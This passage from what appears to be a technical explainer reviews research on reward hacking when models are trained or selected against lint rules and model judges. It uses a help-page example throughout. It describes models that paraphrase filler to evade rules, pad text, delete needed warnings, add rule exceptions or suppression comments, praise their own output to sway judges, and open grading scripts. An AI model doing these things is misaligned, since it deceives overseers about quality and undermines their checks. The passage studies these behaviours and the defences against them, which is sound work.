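The pass rate has risen from 65% to 81%, but the pages have not improved. About 30% of the pages that pass are now bad, up from 12% before training.

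The company can't detect this with the earlier correction, because with the old false-pass rate it gives about 81%, just as it would after a real improvement. The company needs new labels, and more of them than before, because the gap between the judge's pass rates for good and bad pages has shrunk from 75 points to 35.

A model can be trained on the score without RL. Cayir and colleagues trained Llama models on the final drafts from their revision loop, which passed the judge's preferences on to the new models. A company does something similar whenever it fine-tunes its author on pages that passed the checks. To find this kind of pressure, it should check where the training examples came from as well as what the reward was.

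An author trained by RL may also start considering what a grader would reward even when nobody has told it what that is. Its behaviour usually can't reveal this, because when the grader rewards what the user wants, serving the user and pleasing the grader produce the same output. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, using saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one RL run that included no safety training.

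The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain coding style and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. If a model follows the grader, its two copies should write code in different styles. The researchers measured what they call reward-seeking by how far the copies' styles differed in the direction the grader preferred.

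The gap widened as RL went on. It changed much less when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the model had not simply become more responsive to any stated preference. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives figures for an honesty test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task.

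| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

On two of the four main coding tests, the rise during training was smaller and the evidence was mixed. The rise could also have come from later versions absorbing the invented documents better, but the researchers checked this and other explanations and found that none accounted for it. To test the method, they applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that the research group Redwood Research had trained to cheat. That version's average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

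All of these tests involved coding tasks, so nobody knows how large the effect would be for help pages. But the results weaken the assumption that an author can't be writing to pass checks it has never seen. A heavily trained model may guess what a typical judge rewards, or it may try to find out. On some tests, the o3 versions searched for or opened the grading script in up to a third of runs. If the author is an agent with access to the company's files, the company should keep the rules and the judge's prompt where the agent can't read them, unless it wants the agent to know them.

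### Choosing prompts and models by score

The author can be under optimisation pressure even if it is never given a rule or a score. Each time a team tries several prompts and keeps the one with the highest pass rate, it selects for whatever raised that rate. This is best-of-n applied to prompts. Its effects last longer than those of selecting a single output, because a shortcut in the winning prompt affects every page later written with it.

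Wahi gives an example from a working system in which a model reviewed documents and a judge assessed its explanations. Changing the model's prompt to use the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the acceptance rate for those explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

Automated prompt selection can choose a prompt that stops the grader from working. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one model rated code from 1 to 5, a second model rewrote the first model's instructions, and the software kept the version that produced ratings closest to the reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The rating model then returned prose with no ratings, and the software recorded every missing rating as a 3. Because 3 was closer to the average reference rating than the model's real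 ratings had been, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the placeholder.

A prompt is easier to inspect than a model's weights, and anyone who read that prompt would have seen the problem. Reading is less reliable for subtler changes, because a single line can alter a model's output in ways that are hard to predict.

Choosing by score also exaggerates the winner's quality, even when there is no shortcut to find. Suppose the backup company tries 20 prompts, each on its own 100 pages, and every prompt has a true pass rate of 65%. By luck alone, the best one will score about 74% on average. If the company tests it again on new pages, the rate should fall back to about 65%. The same thing happens when comparing models, so the company should record, for each choice, how many candidates it tried and how many pages it tested them on.

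## How lint rules are satisfied without better writing

A lint rule sets an exact threshold. Under a 600-word limit, a help page of 600 words passes and one of 601 fails, whether or not the extra word helps the reader. Often the easiest way to pass is to change a failing draft just enough to meet the threshold.

### One sentence, several ways to pass

*defluff*, a Python package that flags filler in AI-generated text, has a rule against the contrast "it's not X, it's Y". A stricter version also matches "X, not Y", but it is off by default because it flags plain corrections such as "shipped Tuesday, not Wednesday". Suppose the backup company's author has written an empty contrast and needs to clear the alert.

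| Sentence | Default contrast rule | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| It's not a backup, it's peace of mind. | Fails | Nothing |
| It's peace of mind, not a backup. | Passes | Nothing |
| Forget backup. Think peace of mind. | Passes | Nothing |
| It keeps deleted files for 30 days. | Passes | How long they have to restore a file |

The second and third sentences have the same fault as the first. Switching on the stricter rule would catch the second but not the third.

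The author will probably find one of these before the fourth. If it is revising, the alert quotes the matched words, and the smallest fix is to change only those words. If it is being trained by RL, it can only learn from drafts it already produces, and slight variants of its usual sentence are probably more common among them than a sentence built on a fact from the notes.

The documentation for defluff warns that a model optimised against a fixed list "learns to paraphrase the filler rather than remove it". The developer has no training run to demonstrate this, but defluff does miss filler that is worded differently from its list. On 50 examples that the developer labelled, it raised no false alarms but caught only 65% of the texts with filler. The texts it missed used phrases such as "operationalize the ideation funnel".

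An author can also satisfy a rule based on a rate by adding padding. defluff's score is roughly the number of flagged words divided by the total number of words, and by default a text fails at about 8%. A 100-word page with 10 flagged words scores 10% and fails. If the author adds 30 words of padding that aren't on the list, the score drops to 7.7% and the page passes, although it is now worse.

The author can also delete the passage that caused the alert. If the company limits "note that", the quickest fix for "Note that restoring a folder overwrites newer files" is to cut the sentence, which removes a warning the reader needs. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), a study of coding agents that repair rule violations, treats the software equivalent, deleting a feature to remove its defect, as a failure in its own right. It also found that agents asked to review a change with no defect usually edited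 the code anyway.

### When the constraint crowds out the task

The clearest evidence of this kind of gaming comes from instructions that add a checkable constraint to an ordinary request. IFEval, the benchmark used in the VerIF experiments, has only 25 types of constraint, and many models have overfitted to them. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced IFBench, which has 58 new types, such as writing two statements for every question. They also trained a version of TULU 3 by RL, with code checks as the only reward. The last column of the table shows results on a benchmark in which a model judges answers to general requests.

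| Version of TULU 3 | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewarded by code checks only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Rewarded by code checks and a preference model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

One prompt in the paper is a question about how far a flower shop should cut its prices. The answer must also include at least 972 words, six highlighted sections and several unrelated keywords, such as "shoulder" and "interview". The over-optimised model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never mentioned prices.

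For the last row of the table, Pyatkin and colleagues added a model trained on human preferences. A response that met a constraint gained a point if the preference model scored it above a threshold and lost half a point if not. This restored most of the general quality but removed most of the gain on IFBench. Some of that gain may therefore have come from responses that met the constraint by giving a worse answer.

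*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly by scoring each IFBench response twice. Code scored constraint satisfaction from 0 to 100. Model judges scored response quality from 1 to 10, based on how well the response answered the request with the constraint removed.

They first compared current frontier models, using the average score of three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Models that satisfied more constraints tended to give worse answers. All the models answered well when given the request alone, so the difference wasn't due to some models being weaker. Adding the constraint lowered quality, most of all for the models with the highest constraint scores.

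In one case, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation that scored 9.33 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole response was "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which scored 2.00 for quality but which IFBench scores as a complete success. An explanation can easily contain five numbers, though some other constraints do make a good answer harder to write.

The researchers then compared three pairs of models from OLMo 3, an open family whose developers released versions from before and after RL. In every pair, the later version satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers. OLMo 3's RL also covered other tasks, so these comparisons don't establish whether the constraint rewards were responsible.

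The researchers' own training runs are better evidence. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, and an 8-billion-parameter TULU 3. The training data was about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each. When code checks were the only reward, constraint satisfaction rose on average from 26.98 to 44.93, but quality fell in all five cases, on average from 4.51 to 2.96.

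Responses that failed their constraints before training but passed afterwards lost an average of 2.05 points of quality. Responses that passed both times still lost 1.26 points. Quality fell most for constraints on individual words, where responses also became much shorter. When asked to explain a piece of code without repeating any word more than five times, one trained model replied only "config", although before training it had given a proper explanation that also passed.

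GPT-5.6 Sol scored the quality of these responses, and no person checked the scores. If its scores favour longer answers, they may exaggerate the average loss, but "config" is clearly not an explanation.

### How CALIF rewards an answer as well as a constraint

Yoon and colleagues propose a remedy called CALIF, which adds a second signal to the code checks without using a judge. It starts from Bayes' rule. Let x be the request, c the constraint and y the response. Then

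p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The denominator is the same for every response, so the best response is the one that maximises

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The first term measures whether the response meets the constraint, which the code checks. The second measures how likely the response would be if the user had made the request without the constraint. A reward based on code checks omits the second term, so "config" is not penalised for being a very unlikely explanation of a function.

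The second term can be estimated with a copy of the model from before training. Given the request without the constraint, the copy assigns a probability to each token of the response. The response's likelihood score, ℓ, is the average logarithm of these probabilities. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero mean more predictable text.

Simply adding this score to the reward creates another shortcut, because repetitive text is very predictable. When the researchers tried it on Qwen3-1.7B, responses became highly repetitive and their average length grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens. Quality fell to 1.91, lower than with code checks alone.

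CALIF therefore rewards a range of scores. Before training, the original model writes two reference answers to each prompt, one with the constraint shown and one from the request alone. Both are scored against the request alone, giving ℓ₀ for the constrained answer and ℓ₁ for the free one. The free answer usually scores higher. The reward for a new response depends on where its score falls relative to ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, and on r, the share of constraints it meets.

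| Likelihood score of the response | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below ℓ₀ | r | It may answer the request less well than the model did before training. |
| From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | r + 0.1, if r is above 0 | It is about as natural an answer as the model used to give. |
| Above ℓ₁ | 0 | It may be repeating itself to raise its score. |

If ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, there is no range to reward, so a response earns r up to ℓ₁ and nothing above it.

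Suppose ℓ₀ is −1.5 and ℓ₁ is −0.9. "Config", with a score of −5, meets its only constraint and gets a reward of 1. A full explanation that also meets the constraint, with a score of −1.2, gets 1.1. The RL method compares several drafts for the same prompt, so this small difference is enough to favour the explanation. But a good explanation that misses the constraint gets 0, which is less than "config" gets. CALIF therefore helps only when some of the drafts both answer the request and meet the constraint.

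Across the five cases, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64, and quality ended slightly higher, at 4.59. Code checks alone raised constraint satisfaction by more than twice as much.

| Reward used in training | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 22.22 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Code checks only | 41.44 | 2.16 | 152 |
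| Code checks plus likelihood | 36.78 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00 | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67 | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | 550 |

A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model did not achieve the same result. When it was strong enough to restore quality to 3.98, constraint satisfaction was only 23.00.

CALIF also improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons on three other benchmarks, which use written criteria. Training on code checks alone did so in only 14. This makes it less likely that CALIF merely taught the models another way to get high scores from the quality judge.

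The researchers also tried replacing the likelihood bonus with a bonus from a judge. With a stronger model as the judge, quality was a little higher than with CALIF, as might be expected since the reward and the test used the same grading prompt. But CALIF did better on most of the other measures, and it doesn't need a second model.

CALIF needs access to the author's token probabilities and training process, so it can't help a team that only prompts a hosted model. Even with CALIF, the backup company would still need its check on unsupported claims, because very likely text can be wrong. For example, the text could mention a menu option that many backup programs have but the company's program lacks.

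### Banning thousands of phrases

IFBench's constraints are often odd, and a ban on clichés might seem less likely to damage a text. Paech, Roush and colleagues tested such bans on a large scale in *Antislop* (2025). They compared 2,000 stories from each model with human writing to find the words and phrases that model overused. Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people did.

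The simplest way to ban a phrase during generation is to block its first token, but this also blocks every other word that starts with that token. For example, if a model builds "catatonic" from "cat" and "atonic", banning "catatonic" also blocks the word "cat". With 8,000 patterns banned this way, the quality score fell from 68 to 28 out of 100.

After a banned phrase has appeared in full, the Antislop sampler goes back to where the phrase began, lowers the probability of its first token and has the model continue from there. The ban can be partial, so an essay about tapestries can still use the word "tapestry" when no other word fits. At full strength, the sampler removed every banned pattern without lowering the quality score. It also removed every "not X but Y" contrast that a set of regular expressions could match. However, the model produced text 69% more slowly with 1,000 banned patterns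 and 96% more slowly with 8,000.

To avoid that drawback, the researchers trained the model to follow the ban. At the points where the sampler had to go back, their method, FTPO, trains the model to prefer several alternatives over the banned token while keeping its other preferences nearly unchanged. They compared it with DPO, a standard preference-training method.

| Gemma 3 12B | Patterns banned | Reduction in banned patterns | Writing quality | Long stories |
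|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 |

A team that uses a careful method can remove most of a long list of phrases without making the text much worse. FTPO removed up to 92% of the patterns, but the quality score moved by about one point, so the text didn't get much better either. The score came from a model judge whose rubric focused on damage such as repetition and incoherence, so it may have missed an improvement that readers would notice.

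Paech and colleagues expected some new patterns to replace the banned ones. Their software searches again for overused phrases after the first ban, and according to a comment in its settings, two rounds catch most of them.

Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, measured how models replace banned names with other repeated names. Their score is the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories share a name. They gave each model a list of its 20 most common names and told it not to use them. The part of the score due to names the model already overused fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, but the part due to other names rose to 1.4%, the highest of any method they tried. Gemma named 44 characters Hemlock. A Gemma model trained with FTPO on its own list of banned names used Fitzwilliam 51 times.

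The ban still improved variety on balance, since the total fell from about 7.3% to 1.6%. But the new names were less natural. The share of characters with a first name found in official records fell from 52% to 20% in English stories and from 43% to 9% in German ones. Llama 3.3 70B got worse in both variety and naturalness. It had rarely named its characters, but when given a list of names to avoid, it began naming them and called 78 of them Zorvath.

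A running count worked better than a fixed list. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had the model propose several sets of names for each story, then rejected any set with a name that had already become too common. This cut the total to 0.4% and kept the share of real names much closer to its original level, but used about 3.3 times as many tokens. The count limits repetition of any name. Similarly, the backup company could limit how many of its pages share an opening sentence, instead of banning the openings it has noticed so far.

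### When false passes did little harm

Training on a loose rule doesn't always ruin the author. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied tests for computer programs. These tests resemble lint rules because a wrong program that passes once will pass every time. Zhang preregistered the main analyses, fixing the predictions and methods before the data existed.

Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model on the same 250 tasks. One copy was rewarded for passing the original tests, about three per task, and the other for passing a much larger set, about 105 per task. Zhang then scored both copies on new tasks using the larger set.

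The copy trained on the weak tests collected 8.37 percentage points more reward during training but did only 0.20 points worse on new tasks. The upper limit of that estimate was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. Of 2,821 false passes checked in detail, about 48% were programs with real errors. In the rest, the larger set of tests was often at fault, since it sometimes rejected correct programs.

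False passes didn't become more common during training. Two other small models gave similar results. False passes didn't increase in either model when training ran twice as long, although the test on one of them could have missed a moderate rise. Training on the weak tests rewarded these mistakes, but the models had been making the same kinds of mistake before training began.

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) trained models to work out a rule, such as "trains with a red car go east", from examples. The checker only tested whether the answer gave the right direction for each train, so a list of the eastbound trains by name also passed. Partway through training, more answers began to pass than stated a real rule, and the gap kept growing. When the researchers trained an identical model with a checker that renamed the trains first, the gap stayed near zero.

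The difference may come from how widely a shortcut applies. Listing the trains works on every task, so each success makes the same habit more likely. The wrong programs in Zhang's study had little in common, and on the task that produced the most, all 55 programs with real errors were different. Model size alone can't explain the difference, because Zhang's models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the Qwen model that learned to give empty answers had 1.7 billion.

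Most shortcuts around prose rules, such as reversing a contrast, padding a text to dilute its filler or deleting an awkward sentence, work on any page. A team should therefore expect results closer to those of Helff and colleagues. A rule that wrongly passes a few unrelated pages is less worrying than one that authors can evade with these shortcuts.

Zhang also found a quick way to predict where false passes would occur. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the larger set. On tasks this check had flagged, 46% of the programs rewarded in training were false passes, compared with 2% on other tasks. Before using its lint rules as a reward, the backup company could similarly have editors read a sample of pages that pass every rule.

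### Authors that can change the rules

An author with access to the company's files can change the rule, which is easier than rewriting the page. defluff can connect directly to an AI agent and give it tools to check a text, add a phrase to the list of flagged phrases and ignore a phrase. The ignore tool is meant for technical terms, such as "leverage" in a financial report. But an agent that has to clear an alert for "robust" could use it to exempt the word throughout the project, so later pages wouldn't be flagged for it either.

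Some exceptions go inside the checked file. *CodeCureAgent* (2025) describes an agent that sorts warnings about Java code into real problems and false alarms, then fixes the problems and suppresses the false alarms. Adding the comment `//NOSONAR` to a line hides every warning on that line. Another marker hides one rule's warnings throughout a class, including any in code added later, so the agent is instructed to prefer the comment. Vale's comments can also switch off a rule in a help page. An author instructed to make the alerts go away can do so by adding an exception instead of revising the text.

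The simple remedy is to keep the rules, settings and exceptions where the author can't edit them. The author can run its own copy of the linter while it works, but the final pass or fail result should come from a protected copy on another machine. If the author thinks an alert is wrong, it can propose an exception with a reason, and an editor can approve it.

Protecting the rule files doesn't stop the author from switching off a rule with a comment in the page, because the author needs to be able to edit the page. A separate text search can find every such comment, and the page can then fail unless an editor has approved each one.

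The company can also spot a rule change from the record of rules stored with each result. defluff prints a hash, a short code that changes whenever its list of phrases changes, including when someone adds an exception. If the pass rate jumps on the day the hash changes, the company should check the list before crediting the author with better writing.

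## How model-graded checks are gamed

An author can game a judge even when the criteria are kept in a protected file. The judge may wrongly credit text that doesn't meet a criterion. Or it may apply every criterion correctly and still score the worse text higher, because the criteria leave out something readers care about.

Criterion 7b, which checks claims about the reader's files, can be gamed in two ways. The judge could wrongly accept the unsupported claim about sharing settings, or the author could copy every effect in the notes onto the page, including several that matter only to administrators. The notes support all of these effects, so even a perfect judge would pass the page on 7b, but a reader trying to recover a deleted file would have more to read. Only requirement 8, on padding, penalises the extra material.

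### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues designed their training experiments to tell these problems apart. They used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own weighted rubric from RubricHub, a collection of rubrics written by language models. They trained on each subject once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same.

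The three-model panel used as the standard for choosing these judges also graded test answers throughout training, but its grades never influenced it. The panel and the training judge applied the same criteria and weights to the same answers, so any gap between their scores came from the judge.

With the weak judge, the training score kept rising until the end of training or close to it. The panel's score for the medical answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. The model had improved, but part of the rise in its training score came from the judge's mistakes.

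To measure the mistakes, the researchers compared the model's answers every 25 steps. They looked only at criteria that the training judge had newly credited, meaning that the previous answer failed them and the current one passed. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

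Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1. If the panel rejects the criterion weighted 3 and one of those weighted 1, the rate is 4/10, or 40%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The share of new credits that are mistakes would be above zero even if the author weren't gaming the judge, because a judge that sometimes errs will also err on new answers. The share can also rise because the author has run out of real improvements. Each judge's share is therefore hard to interpret on its own, but the contrast between the two judges is clear. The shares are also conservative, because a credit counts as a mistake only if every panel member rejects it.

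Using a more capable model as the author didn't prevent exploitation. When the researchers repeated the medical run under the weak judge with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the panel scored the answers higher, but the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

On HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians, the original model scored 0.214. Training with the weak judge raised the score to 0.293 at step 200, but it fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. A team with a weak judge would have done better to stop early, but could not have told this from the training score. Mahmoud and colleagues found a stopping signal in the model's own token probabilities, which doesn't require a panel. They ran each setting only once, so the best stopping point could differ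 in another run.

With the criteria in its prompt and no training, the original model scored 0.75 with the panel on medical questions, about twice the best score that training under the weak judge achieved without the criteria. The comparison favours prompting, because many of these criteria state the facts that a good answer should contain. A style sheet doesn't contain the answers, but a team should still try putting it in the prompt before training on it.

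### Six kinds of mistake

The researchers sort the mistakes into three broad groups: giving credit when the text meets only part of a criterion, when it leaves the required point unstated, or when it matches only loosely. These groups divide into six types. The examples here apply each type to the backup company's help page.

| Type of mistake | Share | What the criterion requires | What the judge accepts |
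|---|---|---|---|
| Missing part | 32.9% | A warning that restoring a folder overwrites newer files, and a way to avoid it | The warning alone |
| Incomplete list | 3.1% | Three places to look for a deleted file | Two places |
| Inferred content | 17.9% | A statement that the program keeps deleted files for 30 days | "Restore the file as soon as you can" |
| Missing support | 16.6% | Advice to close the file first, with the reason | The advice without the reason |
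| Swapped concept | 8.3% | How to restore an earlier version of a file | How to restore a deleted file |
| Right topic only | 21.1% | A statement that restoring creates a copy | A general paragraph about restoring and copies |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training or between subjects. Training therefore produced more of the mistakes the judge was already making. A team can learn which types to expect by reading a sample of its judge's mistakes on ordinary drafts, although the sample won't show how common those mistakes will become.

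In about half of the cases, the criterion had two parts and the text supplied only one, omitting either a required part or the support for it. Splitting such criteria would prevent this mistake, but a judge could still infer content that isn't there. Language models described and sorted all the cases, so the shares are approximate.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which weakness in the judge the author will find. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted weaknesses of their own choosing, in a test environment called CHERRL. Two copies of the same model, Qwen3.5-27B, read each response. One scores it against the rubric from 0 to 1, and the other looks for a single feature that has nothing to do with the task. The reward is

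reward = rubric score + α × b

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and α is the size of the bonus, which was 0.5 in the main experiments. A response with a rubric score of 0.4 gets 0.9 if it has the feature, which beats a response that scores 0.8 without it. CHERRL records the two parts separately, so the researchers could see when the author began to earn the bonus instead of improving.

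The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of tasks, HealthBench and VerInstruct (the instructions built for VerIF). On each set, they planted four biases in the judge, one per run, so that it gave a bonus for particular words (such as "empower"), a warm closing, praise of the response itself, or a fixed three-part format. They defined the start of hacking as the step by which the bonus had opened a clear gap between the reward and the rubric score and the favoured feature had become common in the top-scoring responses. They tried twelve versions of the thresholds for these two conditions and used the most frequent starting step.

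| Tasks | Planted bias | Step when hacking began | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
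| HealthBench | Fixed format | No hacking | – | – |
| VerInstruct | Warm closing | No hacking | – | – |

The odds ratio measures whether the feature tended to appear in good responses during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in responses that scored above and below 0.5 on the rubric. At a ratio of 0.53, if 10% of the poor responses contained self-praise, only about 5.6% of the good ones did.

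Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature often accompanies good responses, training reinforces both together, so the author soon produces the feature often enough to benefit from the judge's bonus for it. Training doesn't reinforce a feature this way if it mostly accompanies poor responses. If this is right, teams should worry most about judges' preferences for features that good drafts already tend to have, such as clear headings and lists.

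Six runs are weak evidence for a general rule, and the ratios near 1 are imprecise. For the fixed format on VerInstruct, the ratio was 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30. The most convincing contrast is between self-praise, which took more than 450 steps on both sets of tasks, and particular words, which took about 100.

A smaller bonus delayed hacking but didn't prevent it. With α at 0.3 instead of 0.5, hacking of the favoured words on HealthBench began at step 133 instead of step 91.

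Once hacking had begun, most features spread quickly, but the fixed format spread more slowly, probably because it was harder to write. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B directly for each feature, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and the others in 95% to 100%. A stronger author might therefore exploit the same bias faster.

The judge's bonus was available throughout the two runs without hacking. The researchers think the features were too rare in those kinds of response for the author to learn that they raised the score, and that longer training might have changed this. So even if a training run shows no gaming, the judge may still have a weakness that another author, or the same one given more time, could find.

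The planted biases also affected results on benchmarks that offered no bonus.

| Training | IFBench, after training on VerInstruct | HealthBench, after training on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No planted bias | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Fixed format | 27.3 | – |
| Warm closing | – | 43.2 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

Self-praise took the longest to appear but did the most harm. The biases towards particular words and warm closings removed most of the author's potential gain on HealthBench, though it still scored slightly better than before training. The researchers also tested an automated detector against the training steps at which each behaviour was known to start.

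### Telling the judge that the text is good

Models also praise their own answers when nobody has deliberately rewarded them for it. When He and colleagues trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions, the model added statements such as "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" to its answers, which led the judge to give undeserved high scores.

They added two criteria to every rubric. The first is whether the response is clean, without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the second is whether it is complete, with no cut-off last sentence. They say these criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments.

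One example is a request for five jokes about numbers for a kindergarten class. Without the two extra criteria, the author followed most of the jokes with a note on how it met the instructions, such as "meets the counting to 10 requirement". It then listed the instructions it had followed, revised one joke and repeated the whole set several times. The criterion about cut-off sentences probably helps here, because endless repetition tends to reach the length limit. With both criteria, the author wrote one introductory line and five jokes.

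The evidence is a set of examples, with no count of how often self-praise appeared before and after the change. He and colleagues had also trained the judge on people's verdicts, which raised its F1 score for agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728. They credit that training with part of the improvement.

The example given for the better, trained judge is an invitation to a child's dragon-themed party, with a limit of five exclamation marks. With the untrained judge, the author wrote the invitation, counted its exclamation marks for the judge to see, and then repeatedly rewrote it. With the trained judge, it wrote a normal invitation and stopped. But that invitation has ten exclamation marks, so the author had stopped mentioning the limit without learning to keep to it.

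Self-praise in a draft is a mild way of addressing the judge instead of the reader. The judge receives its instructions and the draft in the same input, so a sentence in the draft that claims or requests a verdict can sway it. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar claims of compliance from a model trained on science questions. The judge's prompt should therefore state that a draft's claims about its own quality are not evidence. Requiring quotations, as criterion 7b does, also helps, because "this page is fully supported by the notes" contains no information about the reader's files.

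### When a better score means a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for problems in the rubrics themselves by comparing answers from the medical model trained under the strong judge with the original model's answers on 500 questions. The panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them.

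| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. It covered more of the question but contained more errors and much more padding. A strong judge reduced the damage but did not prevent it. In a comparison of all four runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

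These results depend partly on the prompt the judges get when they have no rubric. Here, they were instructed to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, judged several trained models with this prompt and with another one. One of their models beat the original in 20.7% of comparisons under the first prompt and 88.6% under the second. They didn't report the second prompt's result for standard rubric training, so it is unclear how much of the reversal would survive a change of prompt.

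The result can also depend on which model is the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models compare, without a rubric, a model's answers from before and after it was trained on rubric scores. In medicine, both judges usually chose the untrained model's answer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science they disagreed, with DeepSeek choosing the untrained model's answer in 1% of pairs and GPT in 90%. For writing tasks, both almost always chose the trained model's answer. The evidence that rubric training can make answers worse is therefore strongest in medicine. A company that trains on help pages would have to test the effect itself, preferably by asking readers.

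### Rewards for including things

Mahmoud and colleagues propose that the rubrics reward adding material and rarely penalise adding the wrong material. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what each checks. Criteria that reward including something, such as "Lists at least three symptoms", made up 90.2% of the total weight. Criteria about something to avoid, such as a medical error or an invented requirement, made up only 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group.

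This imbalance is hard to avoid because an expert writing a rubric can list the facts an answer needs, but not every way it could be wrong, misleading or bloated.

During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. An author can add a line about consulting a doctor to almost any medical answer. The share met rose much less for criteria that required a specific fact, from 21.1% to 33.7%.

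The researchers also compared answers the model gave to the same question at different stages of training. Answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01), which suggests that errors rose mainly because the answers made more claims.

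The researchers say that these correlations don't establish a cause. Comparing answers to the same question removes differences in difficulty, but answer length, inclusion scores and errors all rose during training. Quantities that rise over the same period will be correlated even if none of them causes the others. To test the explanation, the researchers would have had to train with a different balance of criteria.

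On HealthBench, where inclusion makes up only 76.1% of the rubrics' weight, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model while judges without it preferred the original on 33% of the questions where both had a clear preference. On the RubricHub questions, the figure was 70%. The lower rate on HealthBench fits the explanation, but HealthBench also has different questions, and people wrote its criteria.

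### Changing the reward to test the explanation

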